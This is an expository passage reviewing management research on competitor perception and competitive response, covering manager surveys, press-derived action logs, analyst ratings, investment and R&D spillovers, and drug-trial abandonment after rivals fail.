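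The link with market share does not prove that accuracy caused the gain. A well-run airline might understand its competitors better and also win more passengers because its service is better. Competitor acumen also concerns priorities, so managers who correctly named a rival's main competitor could still be badly wrong about the rival's costs or future products. Airline managers have only a few competitors to consider, and Tsai acknowledged that in some other industries ranking them "could be a very vague task".

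### Deciding who counts as a rival

Before managers can judge a rival's capability, they have to recognise it as a rival. *Competitive Groups as Cognitive Communities* (Porac, Thomas and Baden-Fuller, 1989) reports interviews with managers of Scottish knitwear firms, who mostly saw other Scottish producers as their competitors, although companies all over the world made knitwear. The paper argues that such a view can sustain itself, because the firms watched one another, made similar products and sold them in similar ways, which gave them more reason to see one another as competitors.

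Reger and Huff (1993), in *Strategic Groups*, found that executives at Chicago banks largely agreed on which banks belonged together, although some banks did not fit neatly into any group. Such agreement doesn't make managers' answers more accurate. If everyone in an industry overlooks the same newcomer, surveying more of its managers will not correct the mistake.

Downing, Kang and Markman argue in *What You Don't See Can Hurt You* (2019) that firms know their direct rivals well but are often poor at spotting companies that may become rivals later. A century ago, American railway owners concentrated on other railways and did not anticipate competition from carmakers. More recently, Amazon became a competitor of Microsoft and IBM when it began selling cloud computing, and of FedEx and UPS when it began delivering parcels.

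To see how far a firm should look for potential competitors, researchers examined 142,446 competitive encounters between 2007 and 2016 among companies that help other businesses manage their dealings with customers. They concluded that a firm should watch its direct rivals, their rivals, and the rivals of those rivals. Companies further away were unlikely to become direct competitors. The data record which companies competed with each other but not which rivals managers had noticed, so they don't indicate how many managers failed to watch the companies they should have.

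Questionnaires that ask managers to list their top rivals can't detect when they have overlooked one, because they won't list it. An overlooked rival could be very capable and still have no effect on the firm's behaviour. An observer might then think the firm is complacent, or even discouraged, when its managers are simply unaware of the rival.

Managers may also recognise a rival but fail to consider what it will do. In *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis*, Zajac and Bazerman (1991) used research on human judgement to argue that this failure could explain why industries build too much capacity, why firms enter markets where they fail and why they overpay for acquisitions. For instance, if five firms all notice that a market has room for one more factory, and each plans as though the other four won't build, they will build five. They would overinvest even though none of them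 had judged its rivals to be strong or weak. The argument was theoretical and did not establish how often managers neglect their rivals' decisions.

### How often managers consider a rival's reaction

*Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003) reports interviews with managers who had recently changed a price or introduced a new product. The interviewers were business students who did not know the purpose of the research. They asked the managers what they had considered before deciding, and what questions they would ask themselves if they were considering a similar move today. Of the 101 managers who gave complete answers, 57 described pricing decisions and 44 described new products.

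The researchers then asked similar questions of 47 executives playing Markstrat3, a business simulation in which competitors' actions strongly affect each team's results. In both studies, they recorded whether people mentioned competitors without prompting. The table gives the percentage of people in each group. Everyone who mentioned competitors is counted in the first column of percentages and in exactly one of the other three. Anyone who mentioned rivals' reactions is counted in the last column, whatever else they mentioned.

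| Decision | Any mention of competitors | Only past or current behaviour | Future moves, but not reactions | Reactions to the firm's own move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product, looking back | 66% | 57% | 7% | 2% |
| Price, looking back | 74% | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| New product, if deciding today | 55% | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Price, if deciding today | 62% | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| Simulation: market entry | 81% | 56% | 21% | 4% |
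| Simulation: advertising | 75% | 54% | 21% | 0% |
| Simulation: price | 95% | 55% | 23% | 17% |

Most managers thought about their competitors, but few mentioned how competitors might respond to the decision they were making. They mentioned reactions most often when discussing pricing, where rivals can see a change and respond quickly. Managers were more likely to say they would consider reactions to a future price change than to say they had considered them in the past, and several regretted not having done so. However, the numbers are small, and the rise from 5% to 18% is a change from about three managers to about ten.

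Managers answering an open question may also have considered a rival's reaction but forgotten to mention it, or thought it too obvious to mention. The percentages probably understate how many managers considered reactions at all. They are better evidence that managers thought less about reactions than about costs, profit targets and customers. The simulation produced similar results, which makes it harder to attribute the survey results to the student interviewers or the mixture of industries.

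Montgomery and colleagues then showed the combined results to 96 other managers and specialists, including people who gathered information on competitors for a living. On average, they rated the pattern 7.3 out of 10 for how well it matched their expectations. When asked to explain it, 90% said internal matters were more important, 81% mentioned company culture and 58% mentioned uncertainty that no amount of work could resolve. Only about 12% said information about competitors was hard to obtain, and 2% said competitors had little effect on one another.

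The researchers concluded that managers neglect rivals' reactions mainly because they expect to gain little from predicting them, and less because predicting them is costly. These two reasons partly overlap, since the researchers counted unresolvable uncertainty as a reason for low returns while acknowledging that it arises partly from the cost of getting information. The survey had also told respondents that internal factors came first in the earlier results, so respondents who answered that internal factors are more important came close to repeating the finding instead of explaining it.

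These results cast more doubt on some economic models than on others. Building capacity to keep a newcomer out makes sense only if the firm has thought about how the newcomer will respond, and few of the managers mentioned such reasoning. In the simple contest, a firm can choose its best reply if it knows how much effort its rival is making now. More than half of the managers in most rows of the table mentioned competitors' past or current behaviour, which might be enough. A model can also describe firms' behaviour reasonably well if they reach the result it predicts by trial and error, but firms have few chances to learn that way when a decision is rare and expensive.

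### From perceptions to later behaviour

A researcher testing whether perceived strength makes firms more aggressive would need to ask managers about a rival's capability, record the firm's later moves against that rival and account for any earlier fighting. The main surveys each cover only part of this. *Competitive tension* and the Turkish study explain where perceptions come from. Tsai and colleagues link perceptions to later market share, which depends on both firms' actions and does not show how aggressive either was. Montgomery and colleagues asked what managers considered but did not track what their firms did next.

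*Anticipating Competitive Tension through the Integration of Managerial Cognition* (Turkier, 2014) comes closer to the subject because it covers competitive tension, aggressiveness and firm performance together. But it is a master's thesis, so it is weaker evidence than peer-reviewed research. A convincing peer-reviewed survey that links the tension managers report to their firms' later aggressiveness is hard to find, and much of the research on how managers perceive their rivals covers only airlines.

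Other researchers use the awareness-motivation-capability framework without asking managers what they believe. Chen, Tribbitt and colleagues (2017), in *Does Rivals' Innovation Matter?*, argue that a rival's heavy R&D spending makes a firm more aware of the threat and more motivated to respond with product moves of its own. They expect the effect to depend on the firms' relative size and performance and on how similar their strategies are. If firms do respond this way, a rival's investment can provoke competition before it has produced anything to sell. But R&D spending doesn't measure what managers believe about the rival, and a firm might launch more products in response to the same new technology as the rival without having noticed the rival's budget.

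## Records of competitive moves and responses

Strategy researchers study how firms treat rivals in practice by collecting newspaper and trade magazine reports of price cuts, product launches and expansions. The reports usually give a date, so with enough of them a researcher can work out which firm moved first, which firm responded and how long the response took. These records cover far more firms than the surveys of managers do, but they contain no direct information about what anyone believed.

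### Turning news reports into data

In *The Red Queen effect*, Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues (2008) studied more than 4,700 competitive moves by the major firms in 11 US industries. They chose industries where public companies with a distinct US business made at least 70% of sales, which let them compare each firm's moves with its results.

The researchers identified almost 77,000 articles and searched them for moves in pricing, capacity, geography, marketing and product introductions, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School, where two of them were professors. When several articles reported the same move, they kept only the earliest article. They then counted the days between a firm's move and a rival's reaction. They ended up with roughly one move for every 16 articles.

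Other researchers use longer lists of moves. Queen's University's Smith School describes a study of US public firms from 2001 to 2022 that used seven categories of moves, including acquisitions and joint ventures. A firm that competes mainly by buying other companies would look passive on the shorter list and aggressive on the longer one.

The log below is invented. It covers a year of competition between two makers of vacuum cleaners, A and B.

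| Date | Firm | Move | Category | Response to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | A | Cuts prices | Pricing | – |
| 24 January | B | Cuts prices | Pricing | A's price cut, 14 days earlier |
| 3 March | A | Launches a cordless model | Product | – |
| 2 April | A | Starts a television campaign | Marketing | – |
| 2 May | B | Launches a cordless model | Product | A's launch, 60 days earlier |
| 15 June | A | Opens a second factory | Capacity | – |
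| 1 September | B | Cuts prices | Pricing | – |
| 11 September | A | Cuts prices | Pricing | B's price cut, 10 days earlier |
| 5 October | A | Starts selling in Canada | Geography | – |
| 20 November | B | Cuts prices | Pricing | – |

A researcher could score the two firms as follows:

- **Volume** is the number of moves. A made 6 and B made 4.
- **Speed** is the average time a firm took to respond. A took 10 days and B took 37.
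- **Variety** is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each category. It is 0 if all of a firm's moves are of one kind. A third of A's moves were in pricing and a sixth in each of the other four categories, so A scores 0.78. Three-quarters of B's moves were in pricing and a quarter in products, so B scores 0.38.
- **Departure from industry norms** is the share of its moves that a firm would have to switch to other categories to match the industry's usual mix. If that mix is 50% pricing, 20% products, 20% marketing, 5% capacity and 5% geography, A scores 23% and B scores 30%.

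Researchers often call variety "complexity" and departure from norms "heterogeneity". *A meta-analytic review of competitive aggressiveness research* (Hughes-Morgan, Kolev and McNamara, 2018) combined earlier studies using these two components of aggressiveness and a third, volume. Which of two firms ranks as more aggressive can depend on the component. For example, firm A is more active and uses a wider range of moves, but firm B departs further from industry norms because it relies so heavily on price.

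Matching responses to attacks also requires judgement. B could hardly have developed a cordless vacuum cleaner in 60 days, so it had probably started work before A's launch. Perhaps both firms had noticed the same improvement in batteries. If the researcher counted only responses within 30 days, the vacuum cleaner would be excluded and B's average response time would fall from 37 days to 14, even though B had done nothing differently.

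### Which moves draw a response

Much of the evidence on responses comes from US airlines. Chen, Smith and Grimm (1992) found in *Action Characteristics as Predictors of Competitive Responses* that a move drew more responses if it affected more competitors and if the markets it attacked mattered more to them. Both factors concern what the defenders stand to lose, so an airline might answer an attack on its most important route whether it thinks the attacker is strong or weak.

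In *Competitive attack, retaliation and performance*, Chen and Miller (1994) argue that a rival will retaliate only if the attack is visible, the market is important to the rival, and the rival can respond in kind without too much difficulty. One illustration is to score each condition from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores. An attack that scores 0.9 for visibility, 0.9 for importance and 0.1 for ease of response gets 0.08, although its average score is 0.63. On this account, a capable rival's move may alarm managers who still do nothing because they cannot match it.

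Rivals' responses may also depend on whether the attacker can back down. In economic models of capacity, an irreversible investment can deter a rival. *Nonresponse and Delayed-Response to Competitive Moves* (Chen and MacMillan, 1992) used game theory to study how irreversible moves affect rivals' responses. *The role of irreversibilities in competitive interaction* (Chen, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2002) examined moves and countermoves among major US airlines, however, and found that the effect depended on the kind of commitment. Internal commitment, which ties the attacker's own organisation to the move, made rivals less likely to respond, slower when they did, and less likely to match the move. Public commitment had the opposite effect on all three.

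The first result supports the idea that firms hold back when they expect an attacker to persist, but the second goes against it. A public commitment may provoke rivals because it is more visible, or because ignoring it would make them look weak. A firm that advertises its determination to frighten rivals may therefore provoke them instead.

An attacker's status can also affect whether its target responds. Campayo-Sánchez, Mas-Ruiz and Nicolau (2025), in *Navigating the Competitive Landscape*, studied attacks in which one firm compares itself with another. The target was more likely to respond if the attacker had higher status or if the two firms competed in many of the same markets. This agrees with Chen's earlier prediction that firms tend to respond when strong rivals attack them. But status is not the same as capability. Targets on the edge of the network of comparisons were also more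 likely to respond, which might be because arguing with a famous firm brings a little-known one attention.

Even the speed of a response is hard to interpret. In *Performance implications of delayed competitive responses*, Boyd and Bresser (2008) argue from US retailing that the relationship between delay and performance is curved, whereas in theory a firm does worse the longer it waits. A slow response therefore doesn't necessarily mean that managers were inattentive or afraid.

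### How rivals drive each other on

Derfus and colleagues found that a firm's moves improved its own performance but also led rivals to make more moves, and sooner, which took away some of the gain. They called this the Red Queen effect, a term already used in biology and ecology. It comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

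Firms may keep making competitive moves even though rivals' responses undo much of the gain, because what remains can still be profitable. Suppose each move earns a firm 10 and each rival response costs it 6. If rivals respond once for every two moves, the firm keeps an average of 7 per move. If they respond twice to every move, it loses 2 per move. The firm's best choice depends on how readily its rivals respond, which it must estimate before acting.

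The effect varied with industry conditions and the firm's market position. According to Maryland's Smith School, managers in slow-growing industries, or in industries dominated by a few firms, should be more cautious about acting because firms there are more interdependent. But Ken Smith, a co-author, said that it was "always better to act, and act quickly". The wider evidence is less favourable, as Andrevski and Ferrier list several studies in which aggressive firms performed better and at least one in which they performed worse. The benefits were greatest in new or fast-changing markets.

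Escalation can also happen over decades. Barnett and Sorenson (2002), in *The Red Queen in organizational creation and development*, apply the idea to the founding and growth of the thousands of retail banks that operated in Illinois between 1900 and 1993. They argue that competition makes a bank learn, which makes it a stronger competitor and forces other banks to learn too. A bank can take part without having an opinion about any particular rival, since falling profits alone may push it to improve.

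Evidence that firms make competitive moves faster when their rivals do is only indirect evidence that they compete more aggressively against rivals they think are strong. A rival's new product may persuade managers that the rival is more capable than they had thought, but it also takes customers away, and either could explain the response. Some moves that look like responses to rivals may also be reactions to a shock that affected all the firms.

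### Analysts' opinions of rivals

Financial analysts' recommendations to buy, hold or sell a rival's shares are public, dated opinions of its prospects, and managers have good reason to follow them. Lien, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *How do financial analysts' recommendations affect firm competitive actions?*, used these recommendations to study 2,282 public firms from 2000 to 2015. When rivals' shares had better recommendations, firms' competitive moves were more intense and varied, and departed less from industry norms.

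Firms facing well-regarded rivals therefore competed harder but more conventionally. They may have copied what seemed to work for those rivals, or managers under pressure may have preferred moves they could easily defend to investors. A researcher who measured only how far firms departed from norms would have concluded that strong rivals make firms more timid.

An analyst's stock recommendation is an imperfect measure of how strong managers think a rival is. An analyst who recommends buying a share is predicting that its price will rise, and the best company in an industry may get a lukewarm rating because its shares are already expensive. Well-rated rivals may also make more moves, so a firm could be responding to those moves rather than to the ratings. Growing demand could also improve the ratings of a whole industry while giving every firm a reason to expand.

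A similar study, *Rivals' Negative Earnings Surprises, Language Signals, and Firms' Competitive Actions* (Guo, Sengul and Yu, 2020), examined 3,202 earnings releases and conference calls by US public companies between 2003 and 2014. It found that firms made more intense competitive moves after a rival had a negative earnings surprise, meaning that it earned less than analysts had forecast. Guo and colleagues explain this as an attempt to exploit the rival's vulnerability. The effect was stronger if the rival's managers used complex or vague language on the call.

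The two studies measure different things. A company that was expected to earn $1.00 a share and earned 90 cents has disappointed investors, but it may still be the most profitable firm in its industry. A competitor could work hard for years to keep up with that company and also take advantage of its bad quarter. Together, then, the studies do not necessarily show that firms are most active when a rival looks either very strong or very weak. That pattern would be the reverse of the simple contest model, in which a firm tries hardest against an equal.

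The result about language comes closer than most to showing that beliefs matter. If two rivals miss their forecasts by the same amount but only one explains the shortfall clearly, competitors may suspect that the other is hiding something worse. But its managers may be evasive because its problems really are worse, and competitors could have learned of those problems from customers or suppliers instead.

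Lien and colleagues also found that rivals' ratings had less effect on the responses of firms whose own shares analysts recommended. Chen, Lien and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Actions under Analyst Pressure*, argue that firms with poorly rated shares make fewer and more irregular moves. According to the Journal of Management Studies, which published the research, it covered 296 chief executives of US public firms from 2004 to 2015, and those with longer time horizons were better at resisting analyst pressure.

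These findings are compatible. For example, a poorly rated firm might make 20 moves a year when analysts rate its rivals poorly and 30 when they rate them highly, while a well-rated firm might make 35 and 38 in the same two situations. The poorly rated firm makes fewer moves overall but responds more to its rivals' ratings, so the two firms' totals would show little about how either reacts to a strong competitor.

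### Rivals' results as a reason to persist

Managers sometimes keep investing in a project that is doing badly, which researchers call escalation of commitment. In *If they can do it, why not us?*, Hsieh, Tsai and Chen (2015) studied how competitors influenced escalation among leading information technology companies investing in China. A firm was more likely to escalate when larger competitors were very active or smaller ones were doing well, and less likely when larger competitors were doing badly.

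Hsieh and colleagues explain this by arguing that managers who want to continue a failing project can point to a smaller company that has succeeded in the same market, but will find the project much harder to defend if a larger company has failed there.

Some of the same behaviour would also make sense for a firm that was only trying to learn whether the market was good. Suppose the firm starts out thinking that good and bad markets are equally likely. A large rival would succeed 90% of the time in a good market and 50% in a bad one, while a small rival would succeed 60% and 10% of the time. The table shows how the firm should revise its estimate of the chance that the market is good after seeing one rival's result.

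| What the firm sees | Chance that the market is good |
|---|---|
| Small rival succeeds | 86% |
| Large rival succeeds | 64% |
| Small rival fails | 31% |
| Large rival fails | 17% |

Success by the small rival is the most encouraging result, because that rival has little chance unless the market is good. Failure by the large rival is the most discouraging, because that rival would usually succeed in a good market. A sensible firm and one looking for excuses might therefore react the same way. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know whether the firm paid less attention to bad news about rivals than good news.

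Here, a rival's strength affects both the threat it poses, which most research emphasizes, and what a firm can learn from it. Managers who see a rival they consider highly capable expanding in China may invest more there because they trust its judgement, even if they don't want to compete with it. Size is only a rough guide to capability, since a small company may succeed because it is better managed.

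### Rivals with a shared history

A firm may react strongly to a competitor because of who that competitor is. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010), in *The Psychology of Rivalry*, define rivalry as a subjective relationship that makes competing against a particular opponent feel more important, regardless of the objective stakes. They mention that the medical device maker Boston Scientific overpaid for Guidant in large part because it was bidding against its rival Johnson & Johnson.

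Kilduff and colleagues tested their ideas on US college basketball, where teams meet regularly and detailed records exist. They asked student sportswriters to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly their university's team felt a rivalry with each of the other teams in its conference (league). The final sample contained 362 writers. To check the writers' ratings, the researchers also surveyed players and coaches from 11 teams, whose ratings agreed closely with the writers' (a correlation of 0.89).

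Kilduff and colleagues then separated the variation in the ratings into four parts. The relationship between the two teams accounted for 50.4%. Oregon State, for instance, gave the University of Oregon the maximum rating of 10, although it gave its opponents 5.5 on average and Oregon received an average of 5.25 from all the teams that rated it. The identity of the opponent accounted for 26.2%, because some teams attracted strong feelings from everyone. Differences in how much rivalry teams felt in general accounted for 4.6%, and disagreement among writers at the same university accounted for the rest.

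Rivalry was stronger between teams that were close together, had similar records or had played each other often. In a model based on geography, the rivalry rating was 0.38 points lower for each extra 100 miles between stadiums and 2.42 points higher for teams in the same state. The analysis controlled for each team's characteristics, so these differences could not arise merely because some teams were more popular or successful.

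Teams also felt more rivalry towards opponents with whom they had historically shared wins about evenly. When Kilduff and colleagues considered this history alongside the similarity of the teams' overall records, only the history had a clear effect, though they advise caution because the two measures overlap a good deal. Long-term history also predicted rivalry better than the previous three seasons did, so a team might keep treating an old opponent as its equal after one of them had declined.

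Successful teams such as Duke and Kentucky attracted more rivalry from their opponents, and weaker teams tended to feel more rivalry towards stronger teams than they received in return. Managers may likewise care most about beating an industry's leader, even if the leader hardly notices them.

Basketball is a convenient setting for studying feelings between opponents, but it is poorly suited to testing whether a strong rival makes firms withdraw. A team has to play the games on its schedule, while a company can leave a market or never enter it. If companies develop similar feelings, though, a researcher who looks only at relative strength will misread some of their behaviour. A firm could respond very differently to two equally capable rivals because it narrowly lost to one of them several years earlier.

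### What the records leave out

Journalists are more likely to miss a confidential discount, a small change to a contract or work on an unannounced product than a national advertising campaign. Rivals are also more likely to miss these moves, so the recorded moves will tend to be the ones that draw responses.

Suppose firms make 50 conspicuous moves and 50 quiet ones, and rivals respond to 60% of the conspicuous moves and 10% of the quiet ones. The true response rate is 35%. If the press reports 90% of the conspicuous moves, 20% of the quiet ones, and every response to the moves it reports, a researcher using press reports will find 55 moves and 28 responses. The measured response rate will be 51%, making firms appear more combative than they are.

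Records can also miss a real response when a firm makes it out of public view. A company that sees a rival launch a better product may start a research project that produces nothing the press can report for three years. The company will appear to have ignored the rival, even though it may have spent a lot on its response.

Restraint is even harder to identify because it leaves no event to record. Kilduff and colleagues note that firms competing in many of the same markets sometimes attack each other less for fear of retaliation, even though they may still feel intense rivalry. In a log of moves, such firms would look much like firms that were content with their position or hadn't noticed each other. The discouragement effect is hard to detect for the same reason. If managers abandon a planned product because they think a rival is too far ahead, the trade press may never learn that the plan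 existed.

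## Investment and research spending data

Companies' accounts cover much of the spending that press reports miss, including research that has not yet produced anything to sell. Drug companies also disclose which projects they are testing on patients and which they have abandoned. But a firm's spending can rise with its rivals' for different reasons. The firm may fear falling behind, it may take their spending as a sign that the market is promising, or it may have noticed the same rise in demand independently.

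### Following rivals' investment

Bustamante and Frésard (2017), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, examined 6,592 US public companies between 1996 and 2011. They measured investment as each year's capital spending divided by the value of the property, plant and equipment the firm already had. This ratio averaged 36%. They identified a firm's competitors by comparing the product descriptions in companies' annual reports. The correlation between a firm's investment and its competitors' investment was between 0.35 and 0.40.

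In their model, a rival's investment affects a firm in two opposing ways. Suppose a furniture maker sees a rival add capacity for 1,000 tables a month. The extra tables will push down prices, so the firm might cut its own planned expansion by 300 tables a month. But the rival may have expanded because it knows demand is growing. If the firm didn't know this, it might also add 500 to its plan to meet that demand, for a net increase of 200. A firm that already knew about the demand would just cut its plan by 300.

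To remove common shocks, Bustamante and Frésard used an instrumental variable, which here is something that changes rivals' investment but isn't connected to what the firm itself knows. Companies in the same city tend to invest at the same time even if they are in unrelated industries, perhaps because their employees exchange news about business conditions. So if the furniture maker were in Austin and its rival in Boston, the researchers would use the investment of Boston companies in other industries, such as footwear, to predict the rival's investment. They would then test whether the Austin firm's investment followed the predicted investment. Since the Austin firm presumably hadn't heard Boston's local news, any response should be to what its rival did.

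Some of the other Boston companies could have had connections to Austin, so the researchers excluded any that were in the same broad industry as the Austin firm, might have been its suppliers or customers, or had competitors in Austin. They also controlled for anything that affected all Austin companies in a particular year.

A one standard deviation increase in competitors' investment raised a firm's own investment by 3.7 percentage points, or about 10% of the average. Without the instrument, the estimate was 4.6 points, which is higher, as expected, because common shocks should inflate it. The 3.7-point estimate is imprecise, as its reported t-statistic of 2.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 6.7 points. In separate analyses of 76 industries, the effect was positive in 61 but statistically significant in only 16.

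As a check, each real competitor was replaced with a randomly chosen company from the same city in an unrelated business. Across 1,000 such tests, the average effect was almost exactly zero. This makes it less likely that the Austin firm was responding to Boston's general business conditions.

However, the method is designed to detect learning, so it can't show much about fear of rivals. Bustamante and Frésard argue that the instrument has to carry information about demand in the firm's own market, because otherwise the firm would have no reason to respond. They say this is why Leary and Roberts (2014), who used share price movements specific to rivals, found no effect on investment. But a rival's shares may also rise because it has found a cheaper way to make its product, which should matter to a competitor. The earlier result could mean that firms don't adjust their investment when a rival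 becomes more capable, or that some invest more and others less.

### Why small firms respond more

Firms smaller than their competitors raised their investment by about 10 percentage points, while larger firms showed no clear response. Firms younger than their competitors or with more volatile share prices also responded more strongly. Bustamante and Frésard treat youth and volatility as signs that a firm has less precise information about its market and so has more to learn from what others do. But small firms are often young and volatile, so these results may overlap.

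In the simple contest model, a weak firm cuts its effort when a strong rival increases its own. The small firms instead invested more when large rivals did, and the effect was stronger for firms whose products were less similar to their competitors'. Learning about demand from rivals' investment would produce this pattern, because firms with nearly identical products probably already know much the same about demand and so have less to learn from each other. If the small firms had invested mainly out of fear, they should have responded most to rivals selling nearly the same thing.

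Firms responded to one another's investment only in more concentrated industries, which fits either explanation. A small firm in such an industry can learn a lot from a few large competitors, and those competitors can also do it more harm.

Managers may also copy rivals to protect their own reputations, since a bad investment looks less foolish if rivals made it too. The researchers reasoned that such copying should be more common where managers' pay depended on their firm's performance relative to others, but they found no significant difference. The response was also positive both in markets where one firm's expansion tends to discourage others and in markets where it tends to encourage them, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to competitive escalation.

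### Which rivals a firm reads about

In *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020) directly observed whether managers were paying attention to a particular rival, which investment figures do not show. US public companies file their accounts, important contracts and descriptions of their plans with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which logs who opens each document online. The researchers matched internet addresses in the log to 579 companies and recorded which competitors' filings each one opened between 2004 and 2015.

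Companies opened more SEC filings when they had good investment opportunities, and they looked more at rivals that had them too. When the US government cut its spending between 2011 and 2013, companies that depended on government contracts reduced their searches more than other companies did. Firms also searched less after cuts in import tariffs exposed them to foreign competition. Stronger competition may have made managers less interested in their rivals, or managers may have turned their attention to foreign rivals, most of which don't file with the SEC and so wouldn't appear in the log.

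When a company's reading about a competitor increased by one standard deviation, its odds of buying that competitor the following year were more than 50% higher. If the odds were 1 to 1,000, they would become about 1.5 to 1,000, so most heavily searched competitors would still not be bought. Searches increased before a deal, peaked around the announcement and remained high for several months. Some of these searches were probably routine checks by buyers that had already chosen a target, so they don't show that something in the filings led to the decision.

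The results for ordinary investment are more relevant to how firms compete. After reading about a rival, firms tended to move their capital and R&D spending closer to that rival's, which suggests that paying attention to a rival does not always make a firm invest more. For example, after studying a rival that spends 9% of its assets on research, a firm that spends 5% would tend to increase its spending, while a firm that spends 12% would tend to reduce it.

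Firms also tended to make their products less like those of the rivals they had studied. Bernard and colleagues suggest, for example, that Amazon could use Netflix's filings to judge how much to spend on programmes, then spend some of it on sport to set itself apart. The researchers consider learning a plausible reason for these patterns. Firms with less similar products copied each other's R&D spending more closely, which supports this view because they presumably knew less about each other beforehand.

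Opening a document is only indirect evidence of belief. An employee may download a rival's accounts without telling senior managers, or may do so because the firm has already decided to expand and needs figures for a presentation. The budget cuts show that a firm's own prospects affect how much it searches, so the same opportunity may increase both searches and investment. The sample also excludes companies that do not own a whole block of internet addresses, so it probably favours large ones.

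### Learning about competition from share prices

Managers may also learn about competition from their own company's share price. On 6 July 2021, the Pentagon cancelled a $10 billion cloud computing contract with Microsoft, and Amazon's shares rose 4.69%. Aktas, de Bodt and Cousin (2025) use this example in *Product market competition, stock price informativeness, and managerial learning* to illustrate how investors' views of a rival can affect a firm's share price.

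A study of US companies from 1989 to 2021 found that movements in the whole market and a firm's broad industry explained about 17% of the variation in the firm's daily share returns. News specific to its 10 closest competitors explained a further 8.7 percentage points. The study calculated this second figure for each firm in each year and used it as a measure of how much the firm's share price reflects competition.

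When share prices contained more of this information, investment followed the firm's stock market valuation more closely. A one standard deviation increase in the measure made capital spending 6% more sensitive to valuation. The effect was notably larger for R&D, particularly among industry leaders and firms that could easily raise money. One reason may be that research is hard to fund with outside money, so firms have to pay closer attention to what investors think.

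The researchers also used changes in the membership of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as a natural experiment. When a company joins the index, its share price tends to move more with those of the other members, so it should reveal less about the company itself. After a firm's close competitors joined, its R&D spending became less sensitive to its own valuation. The sensitivity of capital spending and total investment did not change significantly, so the evidence for a causal effect is limited to R&D.

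The measure does not show whether a strong rival makes a firm spend more. Suppose a competitor announces a breakthrough. If the firm's shares fall, managers who follow the share price will cut research, which would look like the discouragement effect. If investors think the breakthrough will create a larger market for everyone, the firm's shares may rise, and the same managers will spend more. Both cases count as information about competition. Aktas and colleagues remove shocks to the broad industry, but a shock to a narrower group of similar products could still move the firms' share prices together.

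### Research races

Patent race models predict that a firm's research spending depends on whether it is ahead or behind. Two studies from the 1990s tested this prediction. Cockburn and Henderson's 1994 study of large drug companies found that a company's research spending was only weakly related to its rivals' after allowing for common shocks. Companies also tended to have more research success when their rivals did. This evidence suggests that companies behind in a field mostly didn't speed up or drop out because of the leader. They seem to have learned from the leader's results while following their own plans.

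Josh Lerner's 1997 study of disk drives found more evidence of a race. Manufacturers competed to store more data in the same space, and between 1971 and 1988 the firms behind the leader were the most likely to bring out improved drives. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, by contrast, a firm that fell behind never increased its spending. But Lerner measured product improvements. These may have been easier for trailing firms because the leader had already shown what was possible, so they could have made more of them without spending more.

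The two industries also differ in what a firm can gain by finishing second. A manufacturer could still sell a drive slightly worse than the leader's, and its next model might be the best. A drug company that loses a race for a patent may have nothing to sell. A manufacturer could also compare the capacity of its drives directly with a rival's, so it would have had a fairly accurate idea of how far behind it was. A drug company has to judge a rival's unfinished research from patents, papers and trial results.

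### When a competitor's drug trial fails

Drug trials provide a clearer test of how firms react to news about a rival. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects, each a drug intended for a particular disease, that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. He studied whether companies were more likely to abandon a project in the six months after a competitor announced abandoning one of its own.

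A rival's announcement that it has dropped a drug is both good and bad news for a company developing a competing one. Suppose the company gives its drug a 30% chance of success, expects a successful drug to be worth $1 billion, and has to spend another $250 million to find out whether it works. Continuing is worth $50 million on average. With the rival gone, a successful drug might be worth $1.5 billion, which raises the value of continuing to $200 million. But if the rival's drug relied on the same mechanism, the company may also cut its own estimated chance of success to 15%. It would then expect to lose $25 million by continuing, even with less competition.

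Krieger separated these effects by comparing rivals developing drugs for the same disease with rivals using the same technology, meaning drugs that act on the same biological target in the same way.

| Failed competitor | Projects that ever had one | Change in the rate of abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, different technology | 95% | No significant change |
| Same disease, same technology | 10% | 109% higher |
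| Different disease, same technology | 43% | 17% higher |

Companies abandoned an average of 1.2% of projects each quarter. A 109% increase would raise this to about 2.5%, so most companies continued even after their closest competitor failed. Still, learning about the technology mattered more than having one fewer competitor.

In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocked an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited epacadostat's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers also stopped three trials of an IDO drug it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

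When few other companies were working on the same disease, a company was less likely to abandon its project after a competitor with a different technology failed. This fits the idea that rivals discourage investment. A competitor's failure had little effect when many others remained.

Krieger also compared projects that had entered phase II before, after or at about the same time as the failed competitor. All three groups reacted similarly, and the effect of failures in the same technology was largest for projects that had entered first. Followers therefore became more likely to quit, as leaders did, rather than ignoring the news or taking it as a chance to catch up. However, order of entry is a crude measure of who is ahead, because a project that started later may have produced better results.

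Two companies testing the same idea might also discover independently, at about the same time, that it doesn't work. To check this, Krieger looked only at projects too new to have finished their first phase II trial, which typically lasts more than two years, and found similar results. Companies also did not abandon projects at an unusual rate in the nine months before a competitor's announcement, which makes shared bad news a less likely explanation.

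Companies relied less on what competitors did when they had better evidence of their own. For projects in phase III, the final and largest trials, companies did not respond noticeably when a competitor failed in phase II. The older firms in Bustamante and Frésard's study, which presumably knew their markets better, were also less sensitive to what others did.

Having more competitors can make a research project more attractive to a company, because it can learn from their trials without paying for them. In Krieger's data, projects with more than the median number of competitors using the same technology were 24% more likely to be abandoned at any given time. He takes this as a sign that companies had been willing to start riskier projects because they expected to learn from others. Companies may therefore invest in a crowded field without trying to beat a particular competitor.

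Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from competitors' failures, they would have abandoned 129 fewer projects out of 2,550 and spent over $2 billion more on continuing trials. These figures are rough because companies would probably also have started different projects if they had known less about their rivals.

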